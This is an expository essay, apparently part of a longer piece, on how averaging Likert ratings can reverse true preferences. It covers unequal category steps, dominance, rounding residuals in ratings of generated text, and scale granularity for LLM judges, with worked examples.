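# When Likert ratings reverse the direction of a true preference

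## What a rating records and what counts as a reversal

A Likert item is a question that a person answers by picking one of a few ordered categories, such as those from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers usually number the categories 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. The psychologist Rensis Likert described the method in a 1932 paper on measuring attitudes, though NCSE's *As You Likert* notes that two sociologists were using such a questionnaire in 1923. Strictly, a Likert scale is a set of these items whose answers the researcher adds up, but much everyday rating involves only one item. People rate several options, someone averages the category numbers for each, and the option with the highest average wins.

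In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, a study of how people rate computer-generated text, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) argued that that procedure can put the less-liked option first. This doesn't happen in the simplest case, where one person rates two things and keeps the same thresholds between categories. Noise aside, that person may give both the same number but will not give the less-liked one the higher number. Reversals become possible when someone averages the numbers, when raters use the categories differently, or when the rating question asks about something other than the preference.

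### One rater, two options

We can split a rating into two stages. The rater first forms an evaluation on a continuous range, called the latent judgement because nobody observes it. The rater then turns this judgement into a category. A cut-point is the level of the latent judgement at which the rater moves from one category to the next, so an item with five categories has four cut-points. In the simplest case, the latent judgement is the rater's utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome.

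Write u(x) for the utility of x. The rating of x is then 1 plus the number of cut-points that u(x) reaches.

Suppose u(x) > u(y). Then u(x) reaches every cut-point that u(y) reaches, so x gets a category at least as high as y's.

This proof holds however far apart the cut-points are. We can also reason from ratings back to preferences. If a rater with fixed cut-points gives y a 4 and x a 3, the rater values y more.

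A rating can lose the difference between two outcomes that fall in the same category. With cut-points at 2.5 and 3.5, outcomes worth 2.6 and 3.4 both get a 3, while outcomes worth 3.4 and 3.6 get a 3 and a 4, although the second pair is four times closer together. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe such a tie as replacing a preference with indifference. The tie loses information, but it is not a reversal, because the worse option is not rated higher.

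Real raters also vary from one occasion to the next. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, observed that measurement error shows most clearly when repeated measurements of the same thing give different values. Suppose a rater values x at 3.6 and y at 3.4, and the cut-point between a rating of 3 and a rating of 4 is 3.5. On each occasion, mood or attention shifts the latent judgement of each option by −0.2, 0 or +0.2, with equal probability and independently for the two options. Then x gets a 4 with probability 2/3 and y gets a 4 with probability 1/3, and each gets a 3 otherwise. If the rater scores each option once, x gets the higher rating with probability 4/9, the two tie with probability 4/9, and y gets the higher rating with probability 1/9.

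A single pair of ratings can be in the wrong order by chance, but averaging repeated ratings makes this unlikely. With ten ratings of each option, the chance that y has the higher average falls to about 4 percent, and with fifty it is below one in a thousand. The long-run averages, about 3.67 for x and 3.33 for y, are in the right order.

This is sampling error. The problem that matters here is systematic reversal, in which the long-run averages are in the wrong order, so collecting more ratings makes the wrong answer look more certain. From here on, "reversal" without qualification means a systematic one. Ties and differences too small to reach statistical significance don't count as reversals.

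### Three meanings of "true preference"

A reversal is an error relative to some true order, and people use "prefers X to Y" for at least three different orders.

The simplest kind of true preference is one person's ranking of two single outcomes, such as two meals or two summaries. A reversal here means that the person gives the higher rating to the outcome they like less, which cannot happen if the cut-points between rating categories stay fixed.

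Often, though, each option can produce many outcomes. A restaurant serves hundreds of meals, and a text generator writes a different text for every request. Economists call a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat text generators as lotteries. To compare two lotteries, a person needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. For example, whether a restaurant with consistently good meals is preferable to one whose meals are either superb or dreadful depends on how much better a superb meal is than a good one, and how much worse a dreadful one is.

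John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when a single set of numbers can settle such comparisons. Their theorem puts four conditions on a person's preferences:

- The person can compare any two lotteries.
- The comparisons never run in a circle.
- For any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as having it for certain.
- Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged (a condition known as independence, which people sometimes break).

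A person's preferences meet these conditions if and only if we can assign utilities to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows where the numbers come from. Someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. They choose between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until the two options seem equally good. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. Any zero and unit will do, as long as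 the gaps keep the same relative sizes.

The same person now rates the three trips on a three-category item, giving Amsterdam a 1, Bangkok a 2 and Cardiff a 3. The ratings are in the right order. Travel agency X sends all its customers to Bangkok. Agency Y sends 60 percent to Cardiff and 40 percent to Amsterdam.

| | Expected utility | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agency X | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Agency Y | 0.60 | 2.2 |

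The person prefers X, but the mean rating ranks Y first. This is a reversal in the second sense, a reversal of one person's order of two sources, and it occurs whenever Y's chance of Cardiff is between one half and three quarters. Averaging causes the error, even though the rater made no mistake, because it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, when for this person the lower step is three times as large.

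The third order is a group's preference, which can be defined in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that utilities of this kind are not comparable between people. Two people may rank the three cities identically and accept the same gambles, while one loves Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. Their preferences don't provide a common unit of utility. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky define the group's preference by expected expected utility, a quantity they take from the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, which is the average of each person's expected utility over the population. Calculating it requires putting everyone's utilities on the same scale first. A majority vote doesn't require this, but it can give a different answer. Suppose two people out of three value Y at 0.6 and X at 0.5, while the third values X at 0.9 and Y at 0.2. The majority prefers Y, but average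 utility is higher for X, at 0.63 to 0.47. If the mean rating ranks Y first, it matches the majority's preference but reverses the order given by average utility. Anyone who reports a reversal for a group therefore has to say which rule defines the group's preference.

The choice of rule hardly matters for a group when everyone prefers a single outcome x to a single outcome y and rates both using their own fixed cut-points. Each person then puts x in at least as high a category as y, so the mean rating for y cannot be higher than the mean for x, however severe or lenient the individual raters are. This is not guaranteed if different people rate x and y.

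### The dispute over averaging ordinal numbers

The travel agencies went wrong by averaging, and psychologists and statisticians have argued for some eighty years about whether researchers may average such numbers. The argument took its modern form in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). S. S. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, was responding to a British committee that had spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure human sensation. He proposed to call any assignment of numerals according to a rule "measurement", and to sort scales by how freely one may renumber them without losing what the numbers represent.

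| Scale | Permitted renumbering | Example | A statistic that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any swap of one label for another | Numbers on football players | Most common value |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Median |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Temperature in Centigrade or Fahrenheit | Mean |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length, weight | Standard deviation divided by the mean |

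Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities form an interval scale, but the category numbers of a Likert item look ordinal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of agreement ratings from 1 to 7, where there is no obvious reason to think that going from 5 to 6 marks the same increase in strength of opinion as going from 6 to 7. Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that one could relabel five categories as 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing information.

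Relabeling the points on a rating scale can change which option has the higher mean, even when the raters' choices stay the same. Suppose option X receives ratings of 3, 3 and 3, and option Y receives 1, 2 and 5. X has the higher mean, 3 against 2.67. If 3 is relabeled as 7 and 5 as 41, while 1 and 2 keep their labels, X's mean becomes 7 and Y's becomes 14.67, so Y leads. X has the higher median both times, 3 against 2 before the relabeling and 7 against 2 after it.

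This gives a test that measurement theorists call meaningfulness. A claim about the thing measured is meaningful if its truth does not depend on which of the permitted numberings the researcher used. On an ordinal scale, claims about medians pass this test. Claims that one mean exceeds another generally fail it, except under dominance, where one option has at least as large a share of ratings above every level as the other. Its mean is then not lower under any permitted numbering. *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (Zand Scholten and Borsboom, 2009) describes how boys might significantly outscore girls on an ordinal mathematics test, but not after the researcher squares the scores, with no ground for preferring either set of numbers.

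Stevens was less strict than his reputation suggests. He conceded that most scales widely used in psychology were ordinal and that, "in the strictest propriety", means should not be used with them. But he thought the practice had "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often gave useful results, and that outlawing it would serve no good purpose. He warned only that a mean is in error to the extent that the intervals on the scale are unequal.

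The most famous reply came from Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service, who had already complained of a popular "libel" on test scores in *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores* (1952). In his *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953), a professor sells two-digit shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine, and the freshmen complain that theirs are too low. A statistician finds that all the numbers put into the machine average 54.3, with a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's 1,600 numbers average 50.3. The gap is (54.3 − 50.3) / 16 × √1600 = 10 standard errors. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, a random draw produces a gap that large less than one time in a hundred, so the freshmen very probably have a case. The statistician answers "The numbers don't know that" when the professor protests that shirt numbers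 can't be added because they are not even ordinal.

The arithmetic is sound, but Zand Scholten and Borsboom seem right that the statistician's conclusion is about the machine, specifically how strongly it is biased toward low numbers. The numbers are nominal as labels for players, but the machine's bias has equal intervals, because if you pool the output of two machines in equal parts, the mean of the mixture lies exactly halfway between their means. Taking averages is therefore legitimate, and the story is not a counterexample to Stevens's rule. They add that Lord conceded much of this in a second note in 1954, which has been cited far less than the first. There he wrote that anyone who wants a conclusion about an ordinal property that does not depend on the numbering should use methods that rely only on order.

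Anyone may use ordinary statistics to test whether the mean category number is higher for Y than for X. Whether people prefer Y to X is a separate question. A reversal occurs when Y has the higher mean but people do not prefer it to X.

Not everyone accepts that there is a second claim to get wrong. Hand traced much of this disagreement to two theories of measurement. The representational theory holds that numbers stand for relations that exist among things before anyone assigns a number. The operational theory holds that the measuring procedure defines the attribute. Someone who defines preference as the mean rating can therefore never find a reversal, because there is no separate preference for the mean to contradict. This position is consistent, but it abandons the question of whether ratings misrepresent preferences. Hand himself justifies operational measures by how well they predict,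 and an operationalist who wants to know what people will choose still has to worry if they keep choosing the lower-rated option.

Statisticians have mostly objected on practical grounds. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) argued against using scale types to choose statistical methods. Their main reason was that the practice does not work, because the statistics it forbids have given useful results in a wide range of situations. They also cited simulations from the 1960s in which the distinction between ordinal and interval data made little difference for typical data. This is evidence about how often averaging does harm, but it cannot show that averaging is harmless in a given comparison, and averaging does do harm in the travel agency comparison.

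Researchers still differ in how they analyze ordinal data. Syiem and Velloso examined 94 papers from the 2024 meeting of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Among 309 two-group comparisons of ordinal data, they counted 84 t-tests, which compare means, and 95 Wilcoxon tests, which use ranks. They report broad agreement that methods that assume equal steps between ratings do not suit single Likert items, but researchers still disagree about whether they suit sums of many items.

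Using medians or ranks instead of means does not settle the matter either. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models*, a statistician's blog post, gives the example of a treatment that leaves more people feeling slightly unwell and fewer feeling terrible. The order of the categories does not determine whether the treatment helped. A rank test will still produce an answer, but it does so by weighing the two changes in a way nobody chose. In the travel agency example, Y's median rating is 3 and X's is 2, and a random customer of Y gets a better-liked trip than a random customer of X 60 percent of the time. Both comparisons hold under every permitted renumbering, so both are meaningful in the technical sense. The person still prefers X because Amsterdam is so much worse than Bangkok, and no method that uses only the order of the categories can account for how much worse it is.

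## Unequal steps between categories

The mean rating misled the travel agencies' customer because one step between categories was worth three times as much as the other. This can happen on any item with three or more categories, depending on where each option's ratings fall and which steps are large. With two categories there is only one step, so its size cannot affect the order.

Suppose that everything a rater puts in category k is worth the same amount to them, v(k). These values rise with k, but the steps between them can be any size. (Real categories also contain better and worse outcomes, which is a separate source of error.)

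### The mean as a sum of steps

We can treat each rating as a climb from category 1. A rating of 4 climbs three steps, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4, so its value is v(1) plus the sizes of those steps. A rating climbs the step from k to k+1 only if it is above k. When we average all of X's ratings, each step therefore counts in proportion to the share of ratings above k:

mean value of X = v(1) + Σ [v(k+1) − v(k)] × (share of X's ratings above k)

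The sum runs over every step, from k = 1 up to the last category but one. Y has the same formula with its own shares, so v(1) drops out when we subtract:

mean value of X − mean value of Y = Σ [v(k+1) − v(k)] × (X's share above k − Y's share above k)

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018) uses this rewriting to prove a standard result about random variables. Kaiser and Vendrik apply it to happiness surveys in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020).

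The ordinary mean rating is the special case in which every step equals 1, so the difference between two mean ratings is the unweighted sum of the differences in shares. The true difference gives more weight to the larger steps.

### When no recoding can change the order

Recoding, or relabeling the categories with other increasing numbers, can change which option has the higher mean. The identity tells us exactly when.

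Suppose X dominates Y and their ratings differ. Then every difference in shares is zero or positive, and at least one is positive. Every step is positive because the codes increase. The sum is therefore positive, so X has the higher mean under every recoding.

Suppose neither option dominates. Then X has the larger share above some category i, and Y has the larger share above some other category j. X has the higher mean if we make the step just above i large enough relative to the others, and Y does if we instead enlarge the step just above j. Both codings keep the categories in order, so we can't rule out either one from the ratings alone. So when two options' ratings differ, no recoding can change their order if and only if one option dominates the other.

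Kaiser and Vendrik prove the same condition for the effect of an explanatory variable in a regression. They also correct Schröder and Yitzhaki's *Revisiting the evidence for cardinal treatment of ordinal variables* (2017), which required dominance in the happiness people feel, a stricter condition than dominance in the categories they report. According to Kaiser and Vendrik, the earlier proof treated reported happiness as a smooth function of felt happiness, when it actually jumps from one category to the next. The stricter condition still implies the weaker one, as *Comparing latent inequality with ordinal data* (2025) points out, so population shares that cross also rule out dominance in the latent judgements.

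### A reversal worked in full

A diner rates every meal at restaurant A as a 3. At restaurant B, the diner rates 60 percent of the meals as a 2 and 40 percent as a 5. The mean ratings are 3.0 for A and 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2 for B, so B ranks higher.

Suppose the five categories are really worth 0, 2, 5, 6 and 7 to this diner. A rating of 2 means a poor meal, a rating of 3 means a decent one, and the categories above 3 add comparatively little. A's true mean is 5.0, while B's is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 7 = 4.0. The diner therefore prefers A, but the mean rating ranks B higher.

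| Step | True size | A's share above | B's share above | Contribution to A − B, equal steps | Contribution to A − B, true steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 3 | 100% | 40% | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | 0% | 40% | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 4 to 5 | 1 | 0% | 40% | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | | −0.2 | +1.0 |

A has a larger share of ratings above 2, while B has larger shares above 3 and above 4. If the steps are equal, B's lead on two steps outweighs A's larger lead on one, but the true steps give the most weight to the one where A leads.

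This reversal can happen even if the step from 2 to 3 is less than three times as large as each step above it. A is truly better whenever 0.6 times the step from 2 to 3 exceeds 0.4 times the two upper steps together. If each upper step is 1, the step from 2 to 3 only has to exceed 4/3. Equivalently, the value of a 3 has to be more than 40 percent of the way from the value of a 2 to that of a 5. It is 33 percent of the way if the steps are equal, and 60 percent for this diner. The step from 1 to 2 has no effect because neither restaurant gets a 1.

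### How uneven the steps have to be

Any pair of options has a similar threshold, called the critical ratio. To calculate it, we add up the leads in the shares for the option with the higher mean rating, then divide by the total of the other option's leads. The order cannot reverse if the largest step is no more than this ratio times the smallest. The first option's leads count for at least their total times the smallest step, while the other option's leads count for at most their total times the largest. For the restaurants, the critical ratio is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33.

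Other pairs are much harder to reverse. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, invent data on how often Marines and college students feel sad, from "never" to "always". In one scenario the students dominate, with a larger share above every category, so they have the higher mean under any coding. In another the shares cross:

| Share answering above | Marines | Students | Students' lead |
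|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 95% | +35 points |
| Rarely | 45% | 83% | +38 points |
| Sometimes | 40% | 64% | +24 points |
| Often | 30% | 20% | −10 points |

With the categories numbered 1 to 5, the students' mean is 3.62 and the Marines' is 2.75. Schnuerch and colleagues argue that comparing means or ranks is not meaningful here, because the Marines are more often both "never" sad and "always" sad. They are right that one ranking does not describe both ends of the scale. But if the other steps are equal, the step from "often" to "always" would have to be more than 9.7 times as large as each of them (the critical ratio, 97 / 10) to put the Marines first. That is possible if "always" means something close to clinical depression. In the restaurant example, a difference of a third is enough.

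A coding that only just reaches the critical ratio can look odd, because all the steps that favor one option have one size and all the rest have another. Kaiser and Vendrik consider such codings too irregular to matter in practice, and prefer to examine codings in which each step is a fixed multiple r of the one before. For the restaurants, the two means are equal when 0.6r − 0.4r² − 0.4r³ = 0, which gives r ≈ 0.82. A has the higher mean if every step is more than about 18 percent smaller than the previous one. Exactly one value of r produces a tie when the favored option changes only once along the scale, but there may be none when it changes twice, even though some irregular coding would still reverse the order.

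Crossing shares also occur in real data. In American surveys from 1973 to 2006, people chose between "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Kaiser and Vendrik find that as national income per head rose, the shares of both "not too happy" and "very happy" answers fell. With the categories numbered 1 to 3, mean happiness fell slightly. It would have risen if the lower step were more than 2.11 times the upper one. The fall is not statistically significant, and no coding makes the rise significant. Even if the upper step is zero, the p-value is 0.13. Under the definition used here, this would not count as a reversal.

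Shares in a sample can cross by chance even when one option dominates in the population. Schnuerch and colleagues therefore fit four models to the ratings, in which the two distributions are the same, differ by a constant shift, have one dominating the other, or differ in any way. They compare the models using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another. A finding in favor of dominance supports a ranking that no recoding can overturn, but it gives no information about the size of the steps, which matters once the shares cross.

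### Standardizing and ranking the ratings

Analysts often z-score ratings by subtracting each rater's mean from their ratings and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. This can help when raters differ in severity or in how widely they spread their ratings, but it cannot correct unequal steps between categories. Subtracting the mean shifts every category by the same amount, and dividing by the standard deviation scales every step by the same factor, so the numerical steps remain equal even if the true steps are not.

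Say the diner rates ten meals at each restaurant. The twenty ratings have a mean of 3.1 and a standard deviation of about 1.04. After z-scoring, A averages −0.10 and B averages +0.10. B is still ahead, because z-scoring just divides its lead of 0.2 by 1.04. With several raters, z-scoring can change the overall order, because it changes how much each rater's differences count. But it keeps each rater's own means in the same order, even if that order is wrong.

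Converting ratings to percentiles changes the relative size of the steps. Among the diner's twenty ratings, the 2s fill the bottom 30 percent, the 3s the next 50 percent and the 5s the top 20 percent. If we replace each rating with the midpoint of its band, a 2 becomes 15, a 3 becomes 55 and a 5 becomes 90. A now averages 55 and B averages 45, which is the right order.

It is right by luck, though. Suppose the same diner also eats twenty superb meals at a third restaurant and gives each a 5. Among all forty ratings, a 2 becomes 7.5, a 3 becomes 27.5 and a 5 becomes 70. A now averages 27.5 and B averages 32.5. The extra meals have reversed the order of A and B, although nothing about A or B has changed.

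Inferring step sizes from how often people choose each rating has this problem. *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) makes the point about factor analysis, a method for finding the common dimensions behind many items. Standard ordinal models in factor analysis adjust the distances between categories according to how often people use them. The article accepts that equal distances are usually implausible, but argues that distances taken only from the data are no more plausible.

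Comparing the two restaurants directly, meal against meal, prevents the third restaurant from affecting the result. A random meal at A gets a higher rating than a random meal at B 60 percent of the time, so this method also ranks A first. But *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* warns that the method can produce a cycle. Suppose that 40 percent of meals at a restaurant C get a 1 and 60 percent get a 4. Then A beats B 60 percent of the time, B beats C 64 percent of the time, and C beats A 60 percent of the time. To avoid such cycles, a method has to reduce each option's ratings to a single number, which requires deciding how much each step is worth when shares cross.

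### What averaging several items repairs

Researchers often ask several questions about the same thing and average the answers. This reduces random error, as repeating a single rating does. It also gives a finer score, so options that tie on one question may have different averages.

The case for adding up items to order people is stronger than critics sometimes allow. In *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2025) show that the expected sum rises with a latent variable under three conditions: all the items depend on that one variable, answers to different items are otherwise independent, and people higher on the variable never have a lower chance of a higher answer. For items with two possible answers, the psychometrician D. A. Grayson proved in 1988 that, under the same conditions, groups with higher sums have latent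 values at least as high on average. Neither result requires equal steps between categories. Sijtsma and colleagues call this a justification for the "ordinal use" of the sum score.

Ranking two options by their average sums requires more than an expected sum that rises with the latent variable, because the sum can rise faster in some places than in others. In the example that Sijtsma and colleagues plot, the curve is nearly straight in the middle and bends toward the ends. An option with many extreme outcomes can therefore get a misleading mean, because the score compresses the difference between a bad outcome and a terrible one.

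Adding items can correct for unequal steps only if the unevenness differs between items. If the diner answers ten items and uses the same categories on all of them, the averages are still 3.0 for A and 3.2 for B, and a hundred such items would give the same result. But suppose the diner answers two items, and on the second gives poor meals a 2, decent ones a 4 and superb ones a 5. The step from poor to decent is too small on the first item and too large on the second. Averaged over both items, the three kinds of meal score 2, 3.5 and 5, so A's mean is 3.5 and B's is 3.2, which is the right order.

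Averaging several ordinal items reduces the error from treating categories as equally spaced when the items are uneven in different places. But researchers usually give all the items in a set the same response labels, and if people use those labels in the same way each time, the unevenness stays in the average. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) write that averaging "does not solve or even ameliorate" the problems of assuming equal spacing, which seems too strong if read as a general claim. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) likewise warn against hoping that averaging will help.

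### What the defense of means covers

Most researchers average Likert ratings anyway. Liddell and Kruschke looked at articles in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert", and every one that analyzed ordinal data treated it as having equal steps. This practice has a serious defense. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* credits the medical education researcher Geoff Norman with compelling evidence, from real and simulated data, that tests such as the t-test work on Likert data and are generally more robust than rank-based tests. Studies going back to the 1930s find that such tests keep roughly their advertised error rates with small samples, data that are not normally distributed, and numbers that come from ordered categories.

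If two options receive the same distribution of ratings, their means are equal under every coding. Unequal steps can't create a difference between them, so a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate keeps that rate whatever the categories are really worth. If the test finds a difference in means, that is evidence under any coding that people rated the two options differently. There is some dispute about this, since Schnuerch and colleagues cite a comparison on Likert data in which a rank test had better error rates and more power than the t-test.

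Other defenders argue that measurement scales should not dictate the choice of statistics. Gaito (1986), in *Some Issues in the Measurement-Statistics Controversy*, complained that the opposing view confuses statistical analysis with interpretation. Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, also separates concerns about measurement from a test's assumptions, which rarely include the level of measurement. Both seem right, but reversals arise when results are interpreted, and a test with perfect error rates does not prevent them.

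Suppose the diner, or a thousand diners with the same values, rate 1,000 meals at each restaurant. B's lead of 0.2 is then about 4.3 standard errors, so a t-test will almost always find it significant, even though A is still the better restaurant.

The robustness evidence therefore covers whether people rated two options differently. It covers which option they prefer only under a further condition, and either dominance or steps that are close to equal compared with the critical ratio is sufficient. Equal steps can be defended as at least a neutral guess, and *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* argues that for items with three to six categories, assuming them is as defensible as the usual alternative. This is a fair response to the proposal to take the step sizes from the frequencies instead, but it is a weak basis for choosing restaurant B, whose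 lead disappears if the step from 2 to 3 is a third larger than the steps above it.

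## Rounding a continuous judgement to a category

In the restaurant example, every outcome in a category was worth the same to the diner. Real categories contain better and worse outcomes, and this alone can reverse a preference, even if the steps are equal and the rater makes no mistakes. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove this for computer-generated text, but the proof doesn't depend on the options being texts.

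### A text generator as a lottery

A text generator involves two random draws. Someone sends a request, and the system then writes one of many possible replies. We can combine the draws into a single lottery over texts by multiplying the probability of each request by the probability of each reply to it, then adding up the results for each text. This lottery depends on how often each request comes up, so the same system can be a better lottery for one group of users than for another.

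The proof uses an ideal rater whose preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, so they prefer the system with the higher expected utility. They also see the categories as equally wide. They place each text's utility on a range from 0 to 5 and round up, so a utility up to 1 gets a 1, a utility above 1 and up to 2 gets a 2, and so on.

The residual r is the rating minus the utility. Rounding up gives texts with utilities of 1.2 and 1.9 the same rating of 2, so their residuals are 0.8 and 0.1. Rounding up therefore adds the most to the ratings of texts just above a cut-point, and nothing to the ratings of texts at the very top of a category.

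### The two propositions

Each text's rating is its utility plus its residual, so the same holds for averages:

mean rating of X = mean utility of X + mean residual of X

Subtracting the same equation for Y gives

mean rating of X − mean rating of Y = (mean utility of X − mean utility of Y) − (mean residual of Y − mean residual of X)

Proposition 1 follows immediately. The ratings overstate X relative to Y when X has the higher mean residual and understate it when X has the lower one.

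For Proposition 2, suppose the rater prefers X, so that X has the higher mean utility. If the gap in mean utility is smaller than the amount by which Y's mean residual exceeds X's, the right-hand side is negative and Y gets the higher mean rating. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky state only this direction, but the equation also gives the converse. If the utility gap is larger than the residual gap, X gets the higher mean rating, and if the two gaps are equal, the systems tie.

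Suppose every text from X is worth 1.9, while Y's texts are worth 1.2 or 2.2 with equal probability.

| | Utility | Rating | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every text from X | 1.9 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Half of Y's texts | 1.2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| The other half of Y's texts | 2.2 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Mean for X | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Mean for Y | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The rater prefers X by 0.2, but Y's mean residual is 0.7 higher, so Y leads by 0.5 in the ratings.

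Recoding the categories can't fix this reversal. Y never gets a lower rating than X and gets a higher one half the time, so Y dominates X in the ratings and has the higher mean under every increasing set of category numbers. Y also comes out ahead on medians and rank tests. The earlier result that dominance determines the order assumed that a category is worth the same for every option, but here a 2 is worth 1.9 for X and 1.2 for Y.

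If X dominates Y in the latent judgements, it also dominates in the ratings, so a reversal is impossible. In the example, neither system dominates in the latent judgements, because X has the larger share of texts worth more than 1.5 and Y has the larger share worth more than 2. An analyst who has only the ratings would miss this crossing and see a clear win for Y.

### The one-category bound

Residuals lie between 0 and 1, so two mean residuals can't differ by more than 1. A reversal therefore requires a true gap of less than one category. The gap can come very close to that limit. If X's texts are all worth exactly 2, while 99 percent of Y's are worth 1.01 and 1 percent are worth 2.01, then the true means are 2.00 for X and 1.02 for Y, but the mean ratings are 2.00 and 2.01.

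Suppose the steps are equal and the rater uses the same cut-points for both systems. The bound then implies that a lead of more than one full category in the mean ratings always matches the direction of the true preference, but a smaller lead might not. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that systems of similar quality are common in practice, because a new system is often only a small improvement on the best existing one.

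People may round to the nearest number instead of rounding up. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then to give the exact value they would have chosen without the fixed categories. Most exact values lay within 0.5 of the first answer. (The second question came after the first, which may have pulled the two answers together.)

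With this rule, residuals run from −0.5 to 0.5, which is still a range of one category, so the bound stays the same. The mean ratings in the example are now in the correct order, at 2.0 for X and 1.5 for Y, but only because the cut-points have moved. If we make every text half a category better, X's texts are worth 2.4 and Y's are worth 1.7 or 2.7. The mean ratings are then 2.0 for X and 2.5 for Y, so Y is again rated higher.

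The lowest category is an exception because, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out, rounding to the nearest number makes it wider than the others. On a range from 0 to 5, everything below 1.5 gets a 1, so true gaps of up to 1.5 can reverse there.

### More categories

If we divide the same range into more categories, each one is narrower and the bound shrinks. A reversal requires a true gap of less than 20 percent of the range with five categories, 14 percent with seven and 1 percent with a hundred.

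This limits the worst case, but adding a category can still make a particular comparison worse. Here are the original X and Y again, with the rater rounding up and the range from 0 to 5 divided into different numbers of equal categories:

| Categories | X's mean rating | Y's mean rating | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | X |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | Y |
| 6 | 3 | 2.5 | X |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
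| 10 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 25 | 10 | 8.5 | X |
| 100 | 38 | 34 | X |

Only a five-category scale reverses this pair. With 25 or more categories, the bound guarantees the right order because no category is wider than the true gap of 0.2.

The problem was known before anyone raised it for text generators. Krieg (1999), in *Biases induced by coarse measurement scales*, derived equations for the error that coarse scales introduce into a mean. The error depends on the mean and variance of what people are rating, the number of scale points and the rule for assigning values to them. Krieg recommended graphic rating scales, where people mark a point on a line. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also recommend continuous scales. In *Discrete vs. continuous rating scales for language evaluation in NLP*, Belz and Kow found across six experiments that such scales work for judging computer-generated language.

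However, finer scales may make each rating noisier. Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, simulated raters using between 2 and 100 categories and measured how well the ratings recovered the order of the true values. When the raters' error did not depend on the number of categories, the gains leveled off between 5 and 10 categories. When the error grew with each added category, the best number was 7, 5 or 4, depending on how fast the error grew. The simulation assumes this growth, so it doesn't show how fast error grows in real raters.

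For comparing two systems, I would put less weight on this cost than Sun and colleagues do.

A scale that is too coarse can give the wrong answer however many ratings are collected, so a longer scale can be better even if it is noisier and needs more ratings. This advantage is lost if raters use only some of the points. A rater who keeps to multiples of ten turns a 0 to 100 scale into one with eleven categories.

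LLM judges, language models that rate other models' outputs, allow a cleaner test because researchers can read the probability the model gives to each score and calculate an unrounded mean. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports such a test with GPT-4o on pairs of responses where the better one was already known. On a nine-point scale, rounding the mean to a whole number lowered accuracy from 88.0 to 85.2 percent. Rounding can't reverse the order of two scores, so the loss comes from ties, which count as half right. The rounded scores tied in 16 percent of pairs on the nine-point scale, but in only 3 percent on a 99-point scale.

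*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) attributes many of the conflicts between an LLM judge's ratings and its own choices between pairs to coarse five-point scores. With GPT-4o as the judge, a 100-point scale reduced the conflict rate from 28 to 24 percent. Some of this reduction comes from fewer ties, because the measure also counts a tie in one format and a preference in the other as a conflict. Most of the conflicts remained on the finer scale, which suggests that rounding is not their main cause, unless the judge kept to a few round numbers. Longer scales also don't always bring LLM ratings closer to human ratings. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) found the strongest agreement between the two on a scale from 0 to 5.

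### When variation smooths the effect away

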